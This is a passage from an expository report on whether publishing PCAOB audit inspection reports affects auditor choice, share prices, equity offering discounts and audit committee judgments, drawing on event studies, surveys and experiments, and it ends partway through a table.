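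The PCAOB could disclose more even under the present law, which keeps only criticism and potential defects confidential. In a 2020 speech on the PCAOB website, Brown explained that the first Board had also chosen to leave out any description of firms' quality-control systems. A neutral account of how a firm pays its partners or checks its own audits would let readers compare firms. But when the PCAOB adopted a new quality-control standard in 2024, it made the accompanying reporting form nonpublic as well (PCAOB, 2024). Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* that in June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop parts of the standard, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their systems.

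### Why the releases cannot settle the argument

The firms in these studies belong to the minority of criticized firms that did not fix their quality-control problems to the Board's satisfaction. They may have been worse run than the others, had less money, or already been planning to stop auditing public companies. For any of these reasons, they could have lost clients even if the Board had not published its criticism.

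Routine publication would have covered all 101 reports in 2024, instead of only the third or so whose firms failed to deal with the criticism. Clients would have seen the criticism two or three years sooner, when it was more likely to describe the firm accurately, so they might have reacted more strongly than they do to releases now. But their reaction could just as well have been weaker, because publication would no longer have meant that the firm had failed to deal with the criticism, and each firm's criticism would have stood out less among so many.

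Firms would also behave differently if they knew the criticism would be published. Some might fix problems before the inspectors arrived, and others might dispute every finding. Existing releases provide no evidence on this because all the firms involved had a chance to keep the criticism private.

A fairer test would compare firms that only just satisfied the Board with firms that only just failed. The two groups should be similar in most ways apart from publication, so a difference in client losses would be better evidence of publication's effect. The PCAOB would have to supply the data, since outsiders can't see which firms came close. Even this test would measure only the effect of publishing old criticism that firms had failed to fix. Congress would probably have to change the law before researchers could measure the effect of prompt publication for every firm.

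## Whether share prices and the cost of new capital respond

Investors can act on an inspection report more easily than an audit committee can, because a shareholder who loses confidence in the accounts can sell within minutes, while changing auditors is slow and expensive. If investors learn something from the reports, share prices should move when the PCAOB publishes them. Prices do seem to move at small companies when readers can identify the company's audit in the report. There is little sign of a reaction to reports on the large audit firms, whose clients make up nearly all of the stock market's value.

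### How to measure a price reaction

Share prices change every day for reasons that have nothing to do with auditors. To filter these out, researchers use an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return it would normally have had. They estimate how the share usually moves with the market from an earlier period, and then calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

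Here b measures how strongly the share normally follows the market, and a is its average return when the market is flat. The part in brackets is the expected return. Suppose a is zero, b is 1.2, and the market rises 1 percent on the day of a report. The expected return is then 1.2 percent, so if the share rises only 0.7 percent, its abnormal return is −0.5 percent.

Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, called the event window. A common window runs from the day before publication to the day after, which allows for leaks and for investors who take a day to read the report. A longer window includes the reactions of slower readers, but also the effects of more unrelated news.

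A study of share price reactions needs a window that covers the day a PCAOB report becomes public, which can be well after the date printed on it. The latest Deloitte report, for example, came out 12 weeks after its printed date. A three-day window around the printed date would measure the share returns of Deloitte's clients before investors could read the report.

Prices also respond only to surprises. Suppose a company is worth 2 percent more if its auditor gets a clean report than if it gets a deficient one. If investors think both results are equally likely, the price should rise 1 percent after a clean report and fall 1 percent after a deficient one. If they are 90 percent sure of a clean report, the price should rise only 0.2 percent after a clean one but fall 1.8 percent after a deficient one. Over many reports, the rises and falls should roughly cancel out if investors' expectations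 are about right.

Another problem is that the Big Four's clients make up about 80 percent of the value of all listed companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, and the PCAOB posted all four firms' latest reports on the same day. If those reports had lowered every Big Four client's share price by 1 percent, the market would have fallen by 0.8 percent, and a typical client's abnormal return would have been only −0.2 percent. An event study could still detect a shift in investors' preference from one Big Four firm to another, but it would largely miss a change in their opinion of all four.

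### Early studies with positive reactions

In an undergraduate thesis, *PCAOB Inspections and Market Repercussions*, Wade (2014) studied 4,806 companies and the inspection reports on their auditors from 2013. The average abnormal return was positive in all four windows Wade tested, each one to three days long. It was positive for clients of both the Big Four and other annually inspected firms. Wade concluded that investors find the reports relevant and respond favorably to them.

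This is weak evidence. Wade used the dates stamped on the reports, so some of the windows may have closed before the PCAOB published anything. The PCAOB also inspects so few firms annually that the thousands of companies shared only a handful of dates. Subtracting the market's return removes the effect of a general rise in share prices, but Wade's market index gave the most weight to the largest companies, while the average gave every company the same weight. If smaller companies did well on those few days, the average company would have beaten the index whatever was in the reports.

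According to Wade, an earlier event study by Mona Offermanns and Erik Peek used a window from the day before the report to the day after, found generally positive reactions, and suggested that investors had expected worse results. Offermanns (2011), in *PCAOB Inspections and Audit Fees*, summarizes the findings a little differently, saying that the reports were informative to investors and were associated with changes in investors' uncertainty about the quality of companies' accounts.

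Investors may well have been too pessimistic in the first years, before anyone knew what the inspectors would find. This explanation is less convincing for Wade's result, because by 2013 investors had seen reports for most of a decade. Prices could also rise because even a mixed report reduces uncertainty. But a positive average price response alone does not show whether investors distinguished good reports from bad ones.

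### When a finding could be about anyone

A report on a large audit firm gives investors little reason to change their view of any one client. Suppose six of a firm's 1,000 clients had faulty audits, and investors would pay 2 percent less for a company if they knew its audit was faulty. Investors who can't tell which six had faulty audits should give each client a 0.6 percent chance of a faulty audit and mark down its shares by 0.6 percent of 2 percent, or 0.012 percent, which is less than a cent on a $50 share. If the firm has only one client and the report describes a faulty audit, investors know whose it was and should mark down the shares by the full 2 percent, or $1.

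If the companies are all the same size, the total loss across the 1,000 clients is the same as if investors knew the six names. But it is spread so thinly that nobody could detect it among ordinary daily price movements, which are often 1 percent or more. So the lack of a visible reaction doesn't prove that investors ignored the report.

In practice, inspectors look at only a sample of the firm's audits. If they examined 60 and found six faulty, a reader might infer that 10 percent of all 1,000 audits were faulty and mark down each client's shares by 0.2 percent. A reader who already expected a rate of 8 percent would mark them down by only another 0.04 percent, or 2 cents on the $50 share. Even that is probably too much, because inspectors tend to pick riskier audits.

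The assumed 2 percent markdown may also be too high. The Center for Audit Quality reports that only about one in 40 of the deficient audits at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement. If a restatement cuts a company's value by 10 percent, a one-in-40 chance of one justifies a markdown of 0.25 percent. Investors may reasonably mark shares down further for errors that nobody has found yet.

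Audit failures also cost the market fairly little. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The State of Audit Quality* that the value lost around material restatements is about 2.5 basis points of the market's average annual value, or $25 for every $100,000 invested. They argue from this that audit opinions are far more accurate than the PCAOB's deficiency rates suggest. The estimate excludes undetected misstatements, but it suggests that most diversified investors have little to gain from studying inspection reports.

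The dilution argument assumes that the bad news concerns a few audits, but it may concern the whole firm. KPMG's clients had abnormal returns of about −3 percent in 2002 after the firm was implicated in a fraud at the German company ComROAD, according to a study by Weber and colleagues that Wade cites. If investors had started to doubt KPMG itself, they did not need to know which other audits were bad. An inspection report is less likely to have this effect because it contains no overall verdict on the firm.

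American audit firms now have to disclose who led each audit, so bad news about one client can also affect the share prices of the partner's other clients. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that in the days around a client's restatement announcement, the partner's other clients had abnormal returns 0.86 percentage points lower than those of other companies affected by the news. A restatement is much stronger evidence of a bad audit than an inspection finding, but the result suggests that investors use information about auditors when they can trace it to a few companies.

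### Companies that investors can identify

Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, tested this idea on the inspection reports themselves. (Acito worked with a different team on the 2018 study of Big Four clients.) They collected the publication dates by hand, so their event windows do not depend on the dates printed on the reports. They separated companies by whether a reader could link them to an inspection result, which is possible when the auditor has few clients.

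The identifiable companies had positive abnormal returns after clean reports and negative ones after deficient reports. Companies that readers could not link to a particular result showed no price response. An earlier version of the paper, *Market-Based Incentives for Optimal Audit Quality*, called the response of less identifiable companies "muted" instead of absent. Both descriptions fit the dilution argument, which predicts a reaction too small to distinguish from zero.

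Share prices rose after clean reports and fell after deficient ones, which is the best evidence that investors use the content of the reports. Small companies' shares have many peculiarities that can distort an event study, but most of these would push returns in the same direction after every report, so they would not produce this pattern. The result also suggests that at least some investors did not already know what the inspectors had found.

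The contrast with other companies is harder to interpret because part of it may come from company size rather than identifiability. A company whose auditor has only a few clients is usually small, with few analysts and little press coverage, so almost any news about it may matter more to its investors. A fairer comparison would match companies of similar size and coverage, some whose auditors have two or three clients and some whose auditors have 50.

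The paper's abstract gives the direction of the returns but not their size. The size matters because a fall of 0.2 percent would show only that some investors read the reports, while a fall of 5 percent would give the company a strong reason to change auditors. The paper is also preliminary, and the PCAOB, which published it, has not endorsed its conclusions.

These reactions concern a tiny part of the market. Wade cites an estimate that the clients of annually inspected audit firms make up almost 99 percent of the market value of American companies, which would leave only about 1 percent for the clients of all other firms. The reactions matter more to those clients themselves, since many are young businesses that need to raise money.

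### Old news moves prices less

Acito and colleagues also found that prices moved more when the information was more timely. In the earlier version, they concluded that publication delays make the reports less informative.

A delay can make a report less informative, because the auditor may have changed its methods or staff in the meantime, or investors may have already learned the most important facts elsewhere. If an inspection leads a client to restate its accounts, investors learn about the error from the restatement, possibly months before the PCAOB publishes its report.

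Slow reports also differ from quick ones in content, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of delay. Aobdia and colleagues found that reports on small firms take longer when more of the inspected audits are deficient. Worse findings should cause larger price falls, so this difference cannot easily explain why late reports had weaker effects. The delay itself is therefore a more likely reason, unless the worst findings were also the ones that leaked.

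If the delay is the cause, the PCAOB could make its reports more useful to investors by publishing them sooner, without disclosing anything new. But much of the delay comes from the procedure that lets audit firms respond to the inspectors and challenge the draft, so publishing sooner might leave in more findings that the firms could have shown to be wrong.

### The price of new shares

A lower share price affects a company most directly when it sells new shares. A sale of new shares by a listed company is called a seasoned equity offering, and the company usually has to price the shares below the latest market price. If it sells a million shares at $9 when they last traded at $10, the discount is 10 percent and the company raises $1 million less than it would have at the market price.

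Buyers in a share offering want a discount partly because they know less about the company than its managers do. Managers would like to sell shares when the market overvalues them, so an offering gives buyers a reason to be suspicious. A buyer who trusts the audited accounts has less to worry about and may accept a smaller discount. In *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting*, Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues (2023) examined whether companies had to give larger discounts if their auditors had bad inspection reports.

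They analyzed two groups of offerings by American companies.

| | Auditor inspected every three years | Auditor inspected every year |
|---|---|---|
| Offerings | 864 | 2,776 |
| Companies | 490 | 1,266 |
| Period | 2006–2019 | 2009–2019 |
| Average company size | $182 million | $2.6 billion |
| Median share price | $4.17 | $17.26 |
| Average discount | 10.0% | 6.0% |

In the first group, the average discount was 11.4 percent for the 443 offerings by companies whose auditor's latest report listed at least one deficiency, and 8.6 percent for the 421 offerings by companies whose auditor had a clean report. After Abbott and colleagues adjusted for the size of the offering, the volatility of the shares, the number of analysts, earlier restatements and many other differences, the gap was 1.7 percentage points (t = 2.48). For a company selling shares worth $20 million at the market price, that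 comes to $340,000. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.0 points, or about $80,000 to $600,000 for the same company.

The gap remained when Abbott and colleagues left out the 87 offerings by clients of GAAP-deficient auditors, so it did not depend on the most serious findings. Clients' decisions to dismiss their auditors, by contrast, seemed to depend mainly on such findings. Buyers of new shares may be more easily put off than audit committees because they can offer less or buy something else.

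Every annually inspected auditor in the sample had at least one deficiency in every report, so Abbott and colleagues could use only the deficiency rate for this group. They found no significant relationship between that rate and the discount. Brand name may matter more to buyers for these auditors, and inspectors examine only a small share of a large firm's audits.

However, the figures do not establish that buyers treat the two groups differently. When the deficiency rate was ten percentage points higher, the discount was 0.26 points larger in the first group and 0.11 points larger in the second, but the difference between these estimates is smaller than its standard error. The study provides evidence of a link for small auditors and no clear evidence either way for large ones.

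Other comparisons within the first group mostly support the idea that buyers care about the auditor. The gap was 7.6 points at companies that had disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls and 1.4 points at the others. This difference makes sense because a careful auditor matters most when the company's own checks are poor. But only 129 offerings came from companies with such a weakness, so the 7.6-point figure is very uncertain.

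Among offerings within two years of the report, the gap was 4.9 points at companies covered by at most one analyst and zero at companies with more. Buyers who have little else to go on may rely more on what they know of the auditor. The gap also seemed to disappear when the auditor had already warned that the company might not survive, which is a more urgent problem for buyers than the auditor's inspection record.

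Recent reports again appeared to matter more. The gap was 1.9 points for reports less than two years old and 0.8 points for older ones. The direction matches Acito and colleagues' finding for share prices, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant, and Abbott and colleagues describe this evidence as weak.

The discount was smaller if the auditor's previous report had a high deficiency rate. Abbott and colleagues suggest that buyers reward improvement between reports. That is possible, but their estimates imply that a company whose auditor had improved from a 60 percent deficiency rate to 40 percent would get a better price than one whose auditor had two clean reports. It is hard to see why buyers would favor the first company, so the finer details of the estimates may be unreliable.

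### Why the reports may not cause the discount

Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that the association they found may have other causes. Companies choose their auditors, and a company that settles for a poor one may also have careless managers, weak accounts or little money. Buyers could notice those problems without having heard of the PCAOB. When the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, the gap shrank from 2.8 to 1.7 points. Unmeasured differences might explain some of the remaining gap.

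The inspectors' preference for troubled companies could also produce a link between bad inspection reports and low prices for new shares. A small auditor's troubled client may both cause the auditor's bad report and have to sell its shares cheaply.

Companies also choose when to sell shares. Clients of deficient auditors sold shares less often, so those that did may have been unusual. Abbott and colleagues modeled this choice using 9,887 annual observations of companies with small auditors, and the gap remained. This result makes the timing of offerings a less likely explanation, but it doesn't address how companies choose their auditors.

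The discount could be this large even if the dilution argument is right. The median auditor in the first group had 28 clients, so buyers usually couldn't tell whether a finding concerned the company whose shares they were buying. But at the auditors with deficient reports, inspectors had faulted an average of 41 percent of the audits they examined. A buyer who took this rate as typical of the auditor's work would see a good chance that any given client's audit was poor.

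It is less clear why the same reasoning did not move the prices of the less identifiable companies that Acito and colleagues studied. Many of them were presumably clients of large firms, where a finding about one audit is weaker evidence about the others. Buyers may also examine the auditor more closely when they are about to buy new shares. The banks that sell an offering investigate the company first, while most people who trade its shares on an ordinary day do not. Or the reports may have little to do with the discount, and buyers may be reacting to weaknesses they can see for themselves.

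Some evidence suggests that buyers could have known about the reports. Abbott and colleagues note that writers on the investment site Seeking Alpha discuss the auditors of small companies, and four investors told them they knew what the reports contain. Four investors are too few to show how common such knowledge is.

A stronger test would compare offerings just before and just after the PCAOB publishes a report on the auditor. The auditor's work and the company's managers would be much the same in both groups, but only the later buyers could have read the report. With 864 offerings spread over 14 years, few would fall close enough to a publication date, which may be why nobody seems to have tried this.

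### Trusting the inspectors without reading their reports

Investors can benefit from inspections even if they never read the reports. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) examines how strongly share prices respond to earnings news, defined as the gap between a company's earnings per share and the median analyst forecast. If investors trust the figures more, they should react more strongly to the same surprise, good or bad.

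After PCAOB inspections began, share prices responded almost 20 percent more strongly to earnings surprises. A surprise that would previously have moved a share price by 2 percent over the three days around the announcement would now move it by nearly 2.4 percent.

The effect of inspections was hard to isolate, mainly because much else changed after Enron. Gipper and colleagues therefore compared clients of large American auditors with foreign companies that also traded on American exchanges but whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. The first round of inspections of small auditors took three years, so they also compared companies whose small auditors had been inspected with companies whose small auditors were still waiting. In both comparisons, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news from the companies with inspected auditors.

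They also checked two other explanations for the increase. Former clients of Arthur Andersen had the most reason to reassure investors, but the increase was not concentrated among them. The increase also did not come from the new requirement for auditors to examine internal controls, since it was even larger at companies exempt from that rule.

To trust the accounts more, an investor needed to know only that someone independent had started to check audits. The findings alone might have reduced that trust, because the first inspections found quality-control problems at all of the Big Four. The greater trust makes more sense if investors believed that inspections would force auditors to improve.

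The reports may still have helped. Gipper and colleagues list them among the ways investors could learn about the new system, along with the law itself and news coverage. For large auditors, the increase first became significant after the PCAOB had published the reports on its limited 2003 inspections. But these auditors also had more time to improve their work by then, and the study cannot separate the effect of the reports from that of inspections, new standards or penalties.

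Research on foreign companies comes closer to separating the effect of inspections from the effect of their findings. According to Abbott and colleagues, a 2020 study by Lamoreaux, Mauler and Newton found that foreign companies listed in the United States had a lower cost of equity (the return investors demand for holding the shares) if their home country allowed PCAOB inspections. The inspectors' findings made little difference. Lamoreaux and colleagues concluded that investors expected inspections to improve the accounts and were not reacting to the findings. But Abbott and colleagues also cite Nemit Shroff, who found that clients of foreign auditors raised more capital if the auditor had a clean report.

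News about the PCAOB's access to foreign auditors also seems to affect the share prices of American multinationals, which often rely on those auditors to audit overseas subsidiaries. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* reports that these companies' shares fell 0.43 percent when news came that a foreign government had denied the PCAOB access, and rose 0.72 percent when news came that the PCAOB had gained it. Investors had no inspection findings to read at the time. The news may also have coincided with wider changes in relations between the countries, which would affect multinationals in other ways.

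The PCAOB might still lose investors' trust if it stopped publishing the reports. Most people who rely on inspections may never read a report, but the reports let journalists, researchers and rival auditors see whether the inspectors are finding anything. Investors' lawyers may read them too. Abbott and colleagues cite a study by Christensen, Lundstrom and Newton in which audit firms faced more lawsuits after reports that identified deficiencies, although poor auditors would probably attract more lawsuits anyway.

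A critical report can even increase investors' confidence. Dee, Gunny and Strawser, in *Do Investors Perceive Improvements in Fair Value Accounting for Investment Assets*, studied inspection findings about "fair value" assets, which companies record at an estimate of their current price. Level 2 assets have no quoted price of their own, but companies can value them from market data such as the prices of similar bonds. The values of Level 3 assets depend largely on the company's own assumptions.

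Dee and colleagues used share prices to infer how reliable investors considered fair value figures. More inspection findings about fair value were associated with greater perceived reliability for level 2 assets, but not for level 3. Investors may have expected auditors to correct the problems inspectors identified, at least where market data made this feasible. A finding can therefore lower confidence in last year's audit while raising confidence in the next one, and an event study measures only the net effect on the share price.

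## What audit committees and investors say and how they judge in experiments

Auditor changes and share prices show what companies and investors did after a report came out, but not who had read it. Researchers can ask about that in interviews and surveys. Most audit committee chairs the PCAOB interviewed say they have looked at their auditor's inspection report or other PCAOB material, though many rely mainly on what the auditor tells them. In experiments, people who receive inspection results take them into account.

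### Who has read the report

In 2025 the PCAOB's staff spoke with more than 250 audit committee chairs. According to the PCAOB, 65 percent said they had reviewed the latest report on their auditor or other public information on the PCAOB's website. That figure includes any chairs who looked only at a chart of deficiency rates or a guide for audit committees, so the share who had read the report itself may be well below 65 percent.

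The interviewers also worked for the PCAOB, which writes the reports. A chair may not want to tell them that the reports go unread, and may have looked one up shortly before the call. PCAOB's *2024 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2025), which covers the previous round of 272 interviews, explains that the staff interview chairs of companies whose audits they are inspecting. Those chairs have more reason than most to be interested in the PCAOB.

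Almost all the chairs interviewed in 2025 also had auditors that the PCAOB inspects every year. Of the chairs, 82 percent had an auditor from one of the six global networks, and 17 percent had another annually inspected auditor. Fewer than 1 percent, or two or three people at most, used a small American firm that the PCAOB inspects every three years. Researchers have found the clearest reactions to inspection reports among clients of small audit firms, so the interviews provide almost no evidence about the companies where the reports seem to matter most.

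Even so, the reports seem to reach many of the large firms' clients. If a third of the chairs who said yes did so only out of politeness, 43 percent would still have looked at something. That is well above the 28 percent of audit committees that examined peer reviews, and 28 percent was apparently enough to move clients toward firms with better reviews. A shortage of readers therefore probably does not explain why large firms keep their clients after bad reports.

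A better explanation is how audit committee chairs use the results, along with the shortage of other large firms to hire. About four in five assess their auditor at least once a year, most often by talking with managers and other committee members. Many track their auditor's deficiency rate over time and compare it with other firms' rates. Some treat a bad result as a warning, but few seem to regard it as decisive.

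In the 2024 interviews, chairs said the inspection findings were particularly important when they were already thinking of changing auditors. The reports may therefore influence which firm a company hires more than whether it leaves its current one. That would fit the finding that companies switching between Big Four firms tended to choose one with fewer problems in the areas that mattered to them.

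Dwyer, in *Audit Committee Perspectives on Audit Quality and Assessment*, gives another reason why inspection results are seldom decisive. The PCAOB expanded its interviews with audit committee chairs from 88 in 2018 to an expected total of nearly 400 in 2019. Most of these chairs judged audit quality mainly by the team that did their own audit. If that team performed well, many cared less about firm-wide statistics.

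This attitude is sensible up to a point. A chair who talks to the lead partner every few weeks can learn a lot about that partner, whereas the report on a Big Four firm covers about 60 audits that probably don't include the chair's own company. But a partner who is well informed and answers the chair's questions clearly can still sign an opinion without enough evidence.

### The auditor as messenger

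Many audit committee chairs told the PCAOB in 2025 that their audit firm was their main source of information about inspections. Firms present the findings in slides, written summaries or conversation, and some are more open than others.

*Audit committee perspectives on the PCAOB*, published by Tapestry Networks in 2011, describes a meeting between audit committee chairs and Daniel Goelzer, then a PCAOB board member. One chair said that "it's hard to know from those reports what is relevant to us" and that the committee had to ask its auditor. Another suggested that the PCAOB report to each committee on the audit of its own company. The law still prevents the PCAOB from doing so, even when its staff speak by phone with that company's audit committee chair.

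In 2012 some audit committees complained that their auditors would not discuss inspections at all, but by 2024 committee chairs were describing summaries from the auditor as normal practice. Committees can also compare firms more easily, because the PCAOB began showing deficiency rates on its website in July 2023. We can't tell from the interviews how much the use of reports has grown, because the PCAOB spoke to different people each time and did not publish a comparable figure for earlier years.

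Auditors have an interest in making their own inspection results sound good. After EY's 2024 inspection, for example, a partner could have truthfully told a client's audit committee that the firm's deficiency rate had fallen from 37 to 28 percent and that only one of the 64 inspected companies had to restate its accounts. But inspectors also found that EY had issued 18 opinions without enough evidence to support them, and its deficiency rate was the highest of the Big Four. A committee that heard only the favorable facts would have little reason to ask hard questions.

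The profession also advises committees on how to interpret the reports. In September 2025, NACD's website published *Five Questions to Ask the External Auditor About PCAOB Inspections* by Vanessa Teitelbaum of the Center for Audit Quality, which supports NACD financially. Teitelbaum (2025) tells directors that the reports are not report cards and suggests asking the auditor how it responded to the findings, whether any concern the company's industry, and how they affect the company's own audit team. Teitelbaum also suggests asking how the firm compares with others, which is useful advice but slightly inconsistent with the warning about report cards.

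None of the five questions covers whether inspectors looked at the company's own audit, or what they wrote about the firm's quality control in the nonpublic Part II. Those are probably the two most valuable things a committee could learn from its auditor, because it can't find them in the public report. The PCAOB encourages committees to ask about both. Teitelbaum also writes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits the PCAOB from naming the companies, although Brown had called withholding the names a practice the Board could change. A director who believes the law prohibits naming them has no reason to press for more disclosure.

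However, a committee can learn much more from a candid auditor than from the report. In 2011 some chairs said that their firm's national partner described Part II to them orally. Chairs in 2025 also mentioned firms that shared quality-control findings, which led to deeper discussion of training and other remedies. This supports the suggestion that some clients already know what is in Part II when the PCAOB releases it. But other chairs in the same interviews were frustrated at how late the Part II findings came out, which suggests that their auditors had not told them everything.

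An audit committee can check an auditor's summary of Part I against the published report in about an hour, but to check what the auditor says about Part II, it has to ask to see the text, which the auditor is allowed to show.

### Why many committee members discount the findings

Doxey and colleagues interviewed 20 audit committee members, 19 of whom were chairs. All but one of the 20 thought that audits of American public companies were good. The other member cited the PCAOB's 40 percent deficiency rate for 2022 and thought audit quality could improve dramatically. Others knew that inspectors had found many deficiencies but did not think these showed that audits were bad. One said that inspectors can always find something the auditor could have documented better, and asked whether it had any material effect on the accounts.

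The PCAOB had warned committees about this argument in 2012. Members may have picked up the view from their auditors or from their own careers, since many are former auditors or finance executives. They may also be right about many of the findings. Doxey and colleagues cite a count of 4,412 deficient audits between 2004 and 2021, of which only 233, or about one in 19, led to restatements. However, as with the 2025 findings, a low number of restatements doesn't prove that the audits were good.

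The researchers approached 240 committee members through LinkedIn, a personal contact and referrals from earlier interviewees, so the interviewees were not a random sample. People who agree to talk about auditing with professors may well be more satisfied with the system than people who don't reply, and directors also have some reason to defend audits they oversee.

### What the profession's survey of committee members found

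In *Supplemental Data from Audit Committee Members and Investors* (2024), the Center for Audit Quality reports a survey that seems to contradict the PCAOB's figure of 65 percent. In it, 242 audit committee members said how often they visited the PCAOB's Registered Firms website, which has pages on individual audit firms. Seventy-eight percent rarely or never used the site or were unfamiliar with it, and 12 people, or 5 percent, used it often.

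Both results can be true. A committee member who reads one inspection report a year, perhaps as an attachment from the auditor, would count as a reader in the PCAOB's interviews and as a rare visitor in the Center's survey. The PCAOB also counted people who had looked at any public information on its website, while the Center asked about only one part of the site.

The two organizations had opposite interests in the answer. The PCAOB would like to show that people use its reports. The Center, which represents audit firms, published its survey in a letter opposing new disclosure rules and used the low figure to suggest that committees would ignore the extra information. The Center and its member firms distributed the survey, so the respondents may have been clients on good terms with the firms.

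In the same survey, 95 percent said they had most or all of the information they needed to oversee their auditor. This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it looks, because a committee member who has never seen a Part II can't easily judge whether it would have been useful.

The respondents preferred to judge an audit by talking with the auditor. Other surveys had similar results. In one by the Center and NACD, described in NACD's *Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management*, 81 percent of respondents named communication as a top factor affecting audit quality, while 53 percent named the quality of the audit firm. Chairs also told the PCAOB in 2024 that poor communication was a key reason in a few cases where a company had replaced its auditor.

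### What investors say

The audit profession has paid for several surveys of institutional investors, and one included a direct question about inspection reports. For the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Engagement Metrics Report* (2024), KRC Research surveyed 100 investors in May 2024, all at director level or higher in organizations managing at least $500 million. Each chose, from a list of nine, up to three ways they evaluated an audit. Thirty-eight percent chose the PCAOB's inspection report on the audit firm, placing it third behind the auditor's opinion (43 percent) and the audit firm's own report on its quality (40 percent).

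That ranking doesn't establish that inspection reports are among investors' favorite sources. The percentages for the nine options add up to 288, so each option would have received 32 percent on average if respondents had picked at random. With 100 respondents, 38 percent is not reliably different from 32. Some answers do seem to reflect real preferences, though, since only 18 percent chose the audit committee's report to shareholders.

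Eighty-two percent of the investors said they often visited the PCAOB's Registered Firms website, compared with 5 percent of the committee members who answered the Center's other survey. The investors' figure is hard to believe, because committee members hire the audit firms and so have more reason to look them up. Among the 95 investors who visited the site at least sometimes, only 37 percent found the inspection reports there useful. More of them chose the annual and special reports that audit firms file with the PCAOB.

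The sample is also odd for studying shareholders. Eighty-six percent of respondents worked at investment banks, commercial banks or credit unions, and only 2 percent at mutual funds. Some were lenders or risk managers, who may have good reasons to care about audited accounts but are not typical of people who buy shares or vote on auditors.

In the same survey, half of investors thought information about an audit firm's quality control would be extremely helpful, and 41 percent were extremely likely to seek it out if the PCAOB put it on its website. For findings from external reviews, the figures were 49 and 35 percent. These answers give some support to Lennox and Pittman's view that readers would value the criticism the PCAOB withholds. They also suggest that publishing the information would not be enough to reach every investor who values it.

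Two later surveys were more general. In the Center for Audit Quality's *Survey of Institutional Investors* (2025), 85 percent of 309 investors said that public information was completely or mostly adequate for assessing the quality of an audit. The figure was 86 percent a year later in the Center's *Annual Institutional Investor Survey* (2026), which covered 300 investors according to Accounting Today's *Institutional investors trust audits, but want independence*. The questions did not separate inspection reports from other public information, and the surveys' list of nine sources that investors might use for their decisions did not include inspection reports.

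Small changes in wording also made a large difference to the answers. In the 2025 survey, 90 percent of investors trusted the accuracy of audited financial statements completely or greatly. But when asked about the quality of information from different sources, only 68 percent were completely or very confident in audited financial statements, compared with 71 percent for reports by brokers' analysts. There is no obvious reason to trust brokers' reports more than audited financial statements, so some respondents may have been clicking through the questions quickly.

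In the 2026 survey, over 95 percent of investors said that regulatory oversight of auditors increased their confidence in audited accounts. This fits the evidence that investors responded more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, though both could happen without anyone reading an inspection report.

Investors can also leave the matter to the audit committee, but they often can't tell what the committee considered. CPA Practice Advisor's *Disclosures Regarding Audit Firm Oversight Have Plateaued, CAQ Report Finds* describes a study of disclosures by S&P 500 companies. Half of the companies discussed what their committees considered when appointing or reappointing the auditor, up from 13 percent in 2014. The study mentioned inspection reports as one factor committees might weigh, but a company can discuss its choice of auditor without saying whether anyone looked at them.

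### Requests for faster reports

Audit committee chairs and investors both want the PCAOB to publish its inspection reports sooner. Some chairs complained about the timing in 2025, especially for Part II. Investors had complained earlier, and the PCAOB responded, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). It posted the reports on the 2024 inspections of the six largest firms around the end of March 2025, five months sooner than the previous year's reports, which had come out six months sooner than the ones before them.

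CLS Blue Sky Blog dates the reports on the 2025 inspections to August 13, 2026, more than four months later in the year than the previous set, so the delay is almost back to its 2024 length.

These months matter because audit committees choose an auditor on an annual timetable. Most American companies hold their annual meeting in the spring, and shareholders usually vote there on whether to ratify the auditor. A report published in March may be just in time for the committee's discussion, though many companies will already have made their recommendation. A report published in August is too late for that year's vote and will be several months old by the next one.

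Delays in publishing inspection reports also make committees more dependent on the auditor's account. Until then, only the audit firm can tell the committee what the inspectors found. Shareholders have to wait for the report, and Acito and colleagues found that share prices responded less to reports that came out late.

### Choosing an auditor in an experiment

Surveys record what people say they do. An experiment shows every participant the inspection results and measures how their judgment changes, so it doesn't depend on their memory or wish to look diligent. But some participants might never have opened a report in real life, so an experiment can overstate the average effect. Suppose a bad report would make any committee that saw it 20 percentage points less likely to hire an auditor. An experiment would find a drop of 20 points, but if only half of committees see the report, the average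 drop is 10 points.

Abbott, Brown and Higgs (2016), in *The Effects of Prior Manager-Auditor Affiliation and PCAOB Inspection Reports*, tested whether audit committees would use inspection results when management already wanted to hire a particular auditor. Financially literate professionals, standing in for committee members at small public companies, read about a hypothetical auditor that the PCAOB inspected every three years and rated how strongly they would recommend it.

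The researchers varied whether the auditor's inspection results were favorable or unfavorable and whether a manager at the company had an earlier connection with the audit firm, which could make the auditor less independent. They also examined whether the one-year cooling-off period that the law requires in some such cases was enough to remove the concern.

Participants took the inspection results into account even though management had recommended the auditor. A manager's earlier connection with the firm also made participants less willing to recommend it, despite the cooling-off period, but only if the inspection results were favorable. They seem to have used the inspection results as an initial screen, giving little weight to independence if an auditor looked incompetent.

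This result gives some support to the idea that the reports can inform small companies, as does the evidence from actual dismissals at those companies. However, the participants faced no consequences for disagreeing with management, while a real committee member has to keep working with the chief financial officer whose candidate the committee rejected. The participants also had few other facts to consider, so they probably gave the inspection results more weight than they would have in a boardroom.

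Doxey and colleagues used real committee members and gave them more factors to weigh. Seventeen members each compared 12 pairs of imaginary audit teams that differed on up to six attributes. They rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one team to strongly preferring the other. From the 203 usable answers, the researchers could estimate how much each attribute influenced the choices without asking participants how much they cared about it.

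The last column of the table, calculated from the study's estimates, compares two teams that differ in only one attribute, where one has the best level and the other has the worst. It shows how far the average preference moves toward the team with the best level.

| Attribute of the audit team | Worst level | Best level | Shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct opinions in its last ten audits | 6 | 10 | 0.95 |
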